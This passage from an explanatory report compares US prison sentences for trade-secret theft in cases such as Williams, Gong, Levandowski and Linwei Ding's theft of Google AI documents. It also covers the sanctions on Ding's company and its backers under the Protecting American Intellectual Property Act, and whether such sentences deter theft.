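Other sentences for stealing trade secrets vary almost as widely as Chung's and Ding's.

| Defendant | What the case concerned | Main convictions | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yanjun Xu | Jet engine fan blades | Attempt and conspiracy to commit economic espionage | 240 months |
| Dongfan Chung | Shuttle antenna and Delta IV documents | Economic espionage, foreign agent | 188 months |
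| Walter Liew | DuPont's titanium dioxide process | Economic espionage, theft | 180 months, at his first sentencing in 2014 |
| Peter Williams | Eight hacking tools | Theft | 87 months |
| Chenguang Gong | Missile-detection sensors | Theft | 46 months |
| Xiaoqing Zheng | Turbine seals | Conspiracy to commit economic espionage | 24 months |
| Hao Zhang | Wireless filters | Economic espionage, theft | 18 months |
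| Anthony Levandowski | Google's self-driving cars | Theft | 18 months |
| Linwei Ding | Google's AI computing systems | Theft | 12 months less a day |

An espionage conviction does not guarantee a long sentence. Zheng received 24 months, and the appeals court in *United States v. Zheng* rejected his argument that his guideline range was too high. Williams, who was never convicted of economic espionage, received a sentence more than three times as long.

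Williams worked for an American defence contractor. According to the U.S. State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026), between 2022 and 2025 he stole eight "zero-day exploits", which are techniques for attacking software through unpatched flaws. He sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker that advertises to customers including the Russian government. Prosecutors put his employer's loss at $35 million. His case is the best guide to what could happen to someone who sells model weights, because he completed the sale, the buyer could use the tools immediately, and the government had a loss figure to give the judge. Ding, by contrast, had no buyer for Google's documents, and his lawyers disputed the entire alleged loss.

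Gong's sentence shows that a secret's stated value may matter little. Some of the files he copied contained blueprints for sensors that detect nuclear missile launches. In *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*, the U.S. Attorney's Office describes the secrets as worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A loss of $200 million would have put him at offense level 32 under the table then in force. Full credit for pleading guilty would have lowered that to level 29, which carries 87 to 108 months. He got 46 months, a $100,000 fine and $77,408 in restitution. The judge must either have used a much lower loss or gone far below the range.

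Levandowski is the closest match to Ding in that he also took Google's secrets and faced sentencing in San Francisco. He admitted one of 33 counts in 2020 and was sentenced to 18 months in prison, a $95,000 fine and $756,499 in restitution, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump pardoned him before he served any time.

### Sanctions on Ding's company and its backers

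The government can also punish those who stood to gain from a theft, without convicting anyone. On 19 October 2026, two months after Ding's espionage acquittal, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023. China Money Network (2026) lists them as Zhisuan, the company Ding founded, and four businesses belonging to MiraclePlus, the start-up programme to which he had applied: its management company, two investment funds and a partnership that one of the funds owns.

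The Act requires sanctions on foreign persons who knowingly engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft poses a significant threat to the country's security or economy. It also covers those who provide significant support for such a theft. The executive branch decides whether that has happened, and does not have to prove it beyond reasonable doubt or show that a foreign government was meant to benefit. A successful appeal by Ding would not automatically lift the sanctions.

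Americans may no longer invest in the five entities or buy significant amounts of their shares or debt. The Treasury put them on its list for "menu-based" sanctions, under which the government chooses particular restrictions, rather than on the better-known list that freezes a target's property. The restrictions probably matter little to Zhisuan, which had barely begun to operate. MiraclePlus has more to lose because its business is raising and investing money, and other investors may avoid a fund that the US government has linked to theft.

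The State Department first used the Act in February 2026, in the Williams case. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) names the targets as Operation Zero, its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, and an affiliated company in the United Arab Emirates. Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* points out that lawsuits and prosecutions are often inadequate when the people who benefit from a theft are overseas. Prosecutors pursued the Pangang companies for 14 years without a verdict, whereas the sanctions on Ding's backers came less than three years after he left Google.

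A ban on American investment might do little harm to a Chinese AI developer that bought stolen weights, especially if the state was funding it. Cutting the developer off from advanced chips or banks would hurt it more, and the Act allows both export and banking restrictions. None of these measures would recover the weights. Sanctions also involve no public trial, so a wrongly accused company would have much less opportunity to test the evidence than Ding had.

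### Whether the sentences deter anyone

Carney wanted Chung's sentence to deter China, and the head of the FBI's Los Angeles office said it should "send a strong message" to others thinking of stealing American secrets. There is little evidence that it deterred anyone. Nobody seems to have measured whether sentences under the EEA affect how often people steal trade secrets. Measuring this would be difficult because nobody knows how many thefts go undetected, so a rise in prosecutions could mean more theft or better detection.

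Individual cases are also weak evidence about deterrence. Gong was applying to Chinese talent programmes by 2014, four years after Chung's sentencing, and began copying his employer's files in 2023. Ding began uploading Google's documents less than two months after a jury convicted Zheng. The threat of prison did not stop either man, but engineers who considered stealing and decided against it never appear in court records.

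The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the evidence on deterrence in 2013 and found that a greater chance of being caught deters people, while making long sentences longer does little. Most of that evidence concerns crimes such as burglary and drink-driving. An engineer at an AI company may plan more carefully than a burglar and has a large salary to lose, so a conviction could be a strong deterrent even with a short sentence.

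The chance of being caught may not seem high to such an engineer, since Google missed Ding's main uploads for 19 months. If one thief in ten is caught and serves a year, the average penalty per theft is a little over a month in prison. Either raising the sentence to ten years or catching every thief would increase that average tenfold, but if Nagin's findings carry over, catching more thieves would deter theft far more than lengthening sentences.

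Prison sentences probably have the least effect on foreign governments. The prisoner exchange with China freed Xu two years after a judge sentenced him to 20 years. An intelligence service that expects to recover its officers can accept that some will spend time in prison. If it recruits an engineer at an American lab, the engineer serves the sentence.
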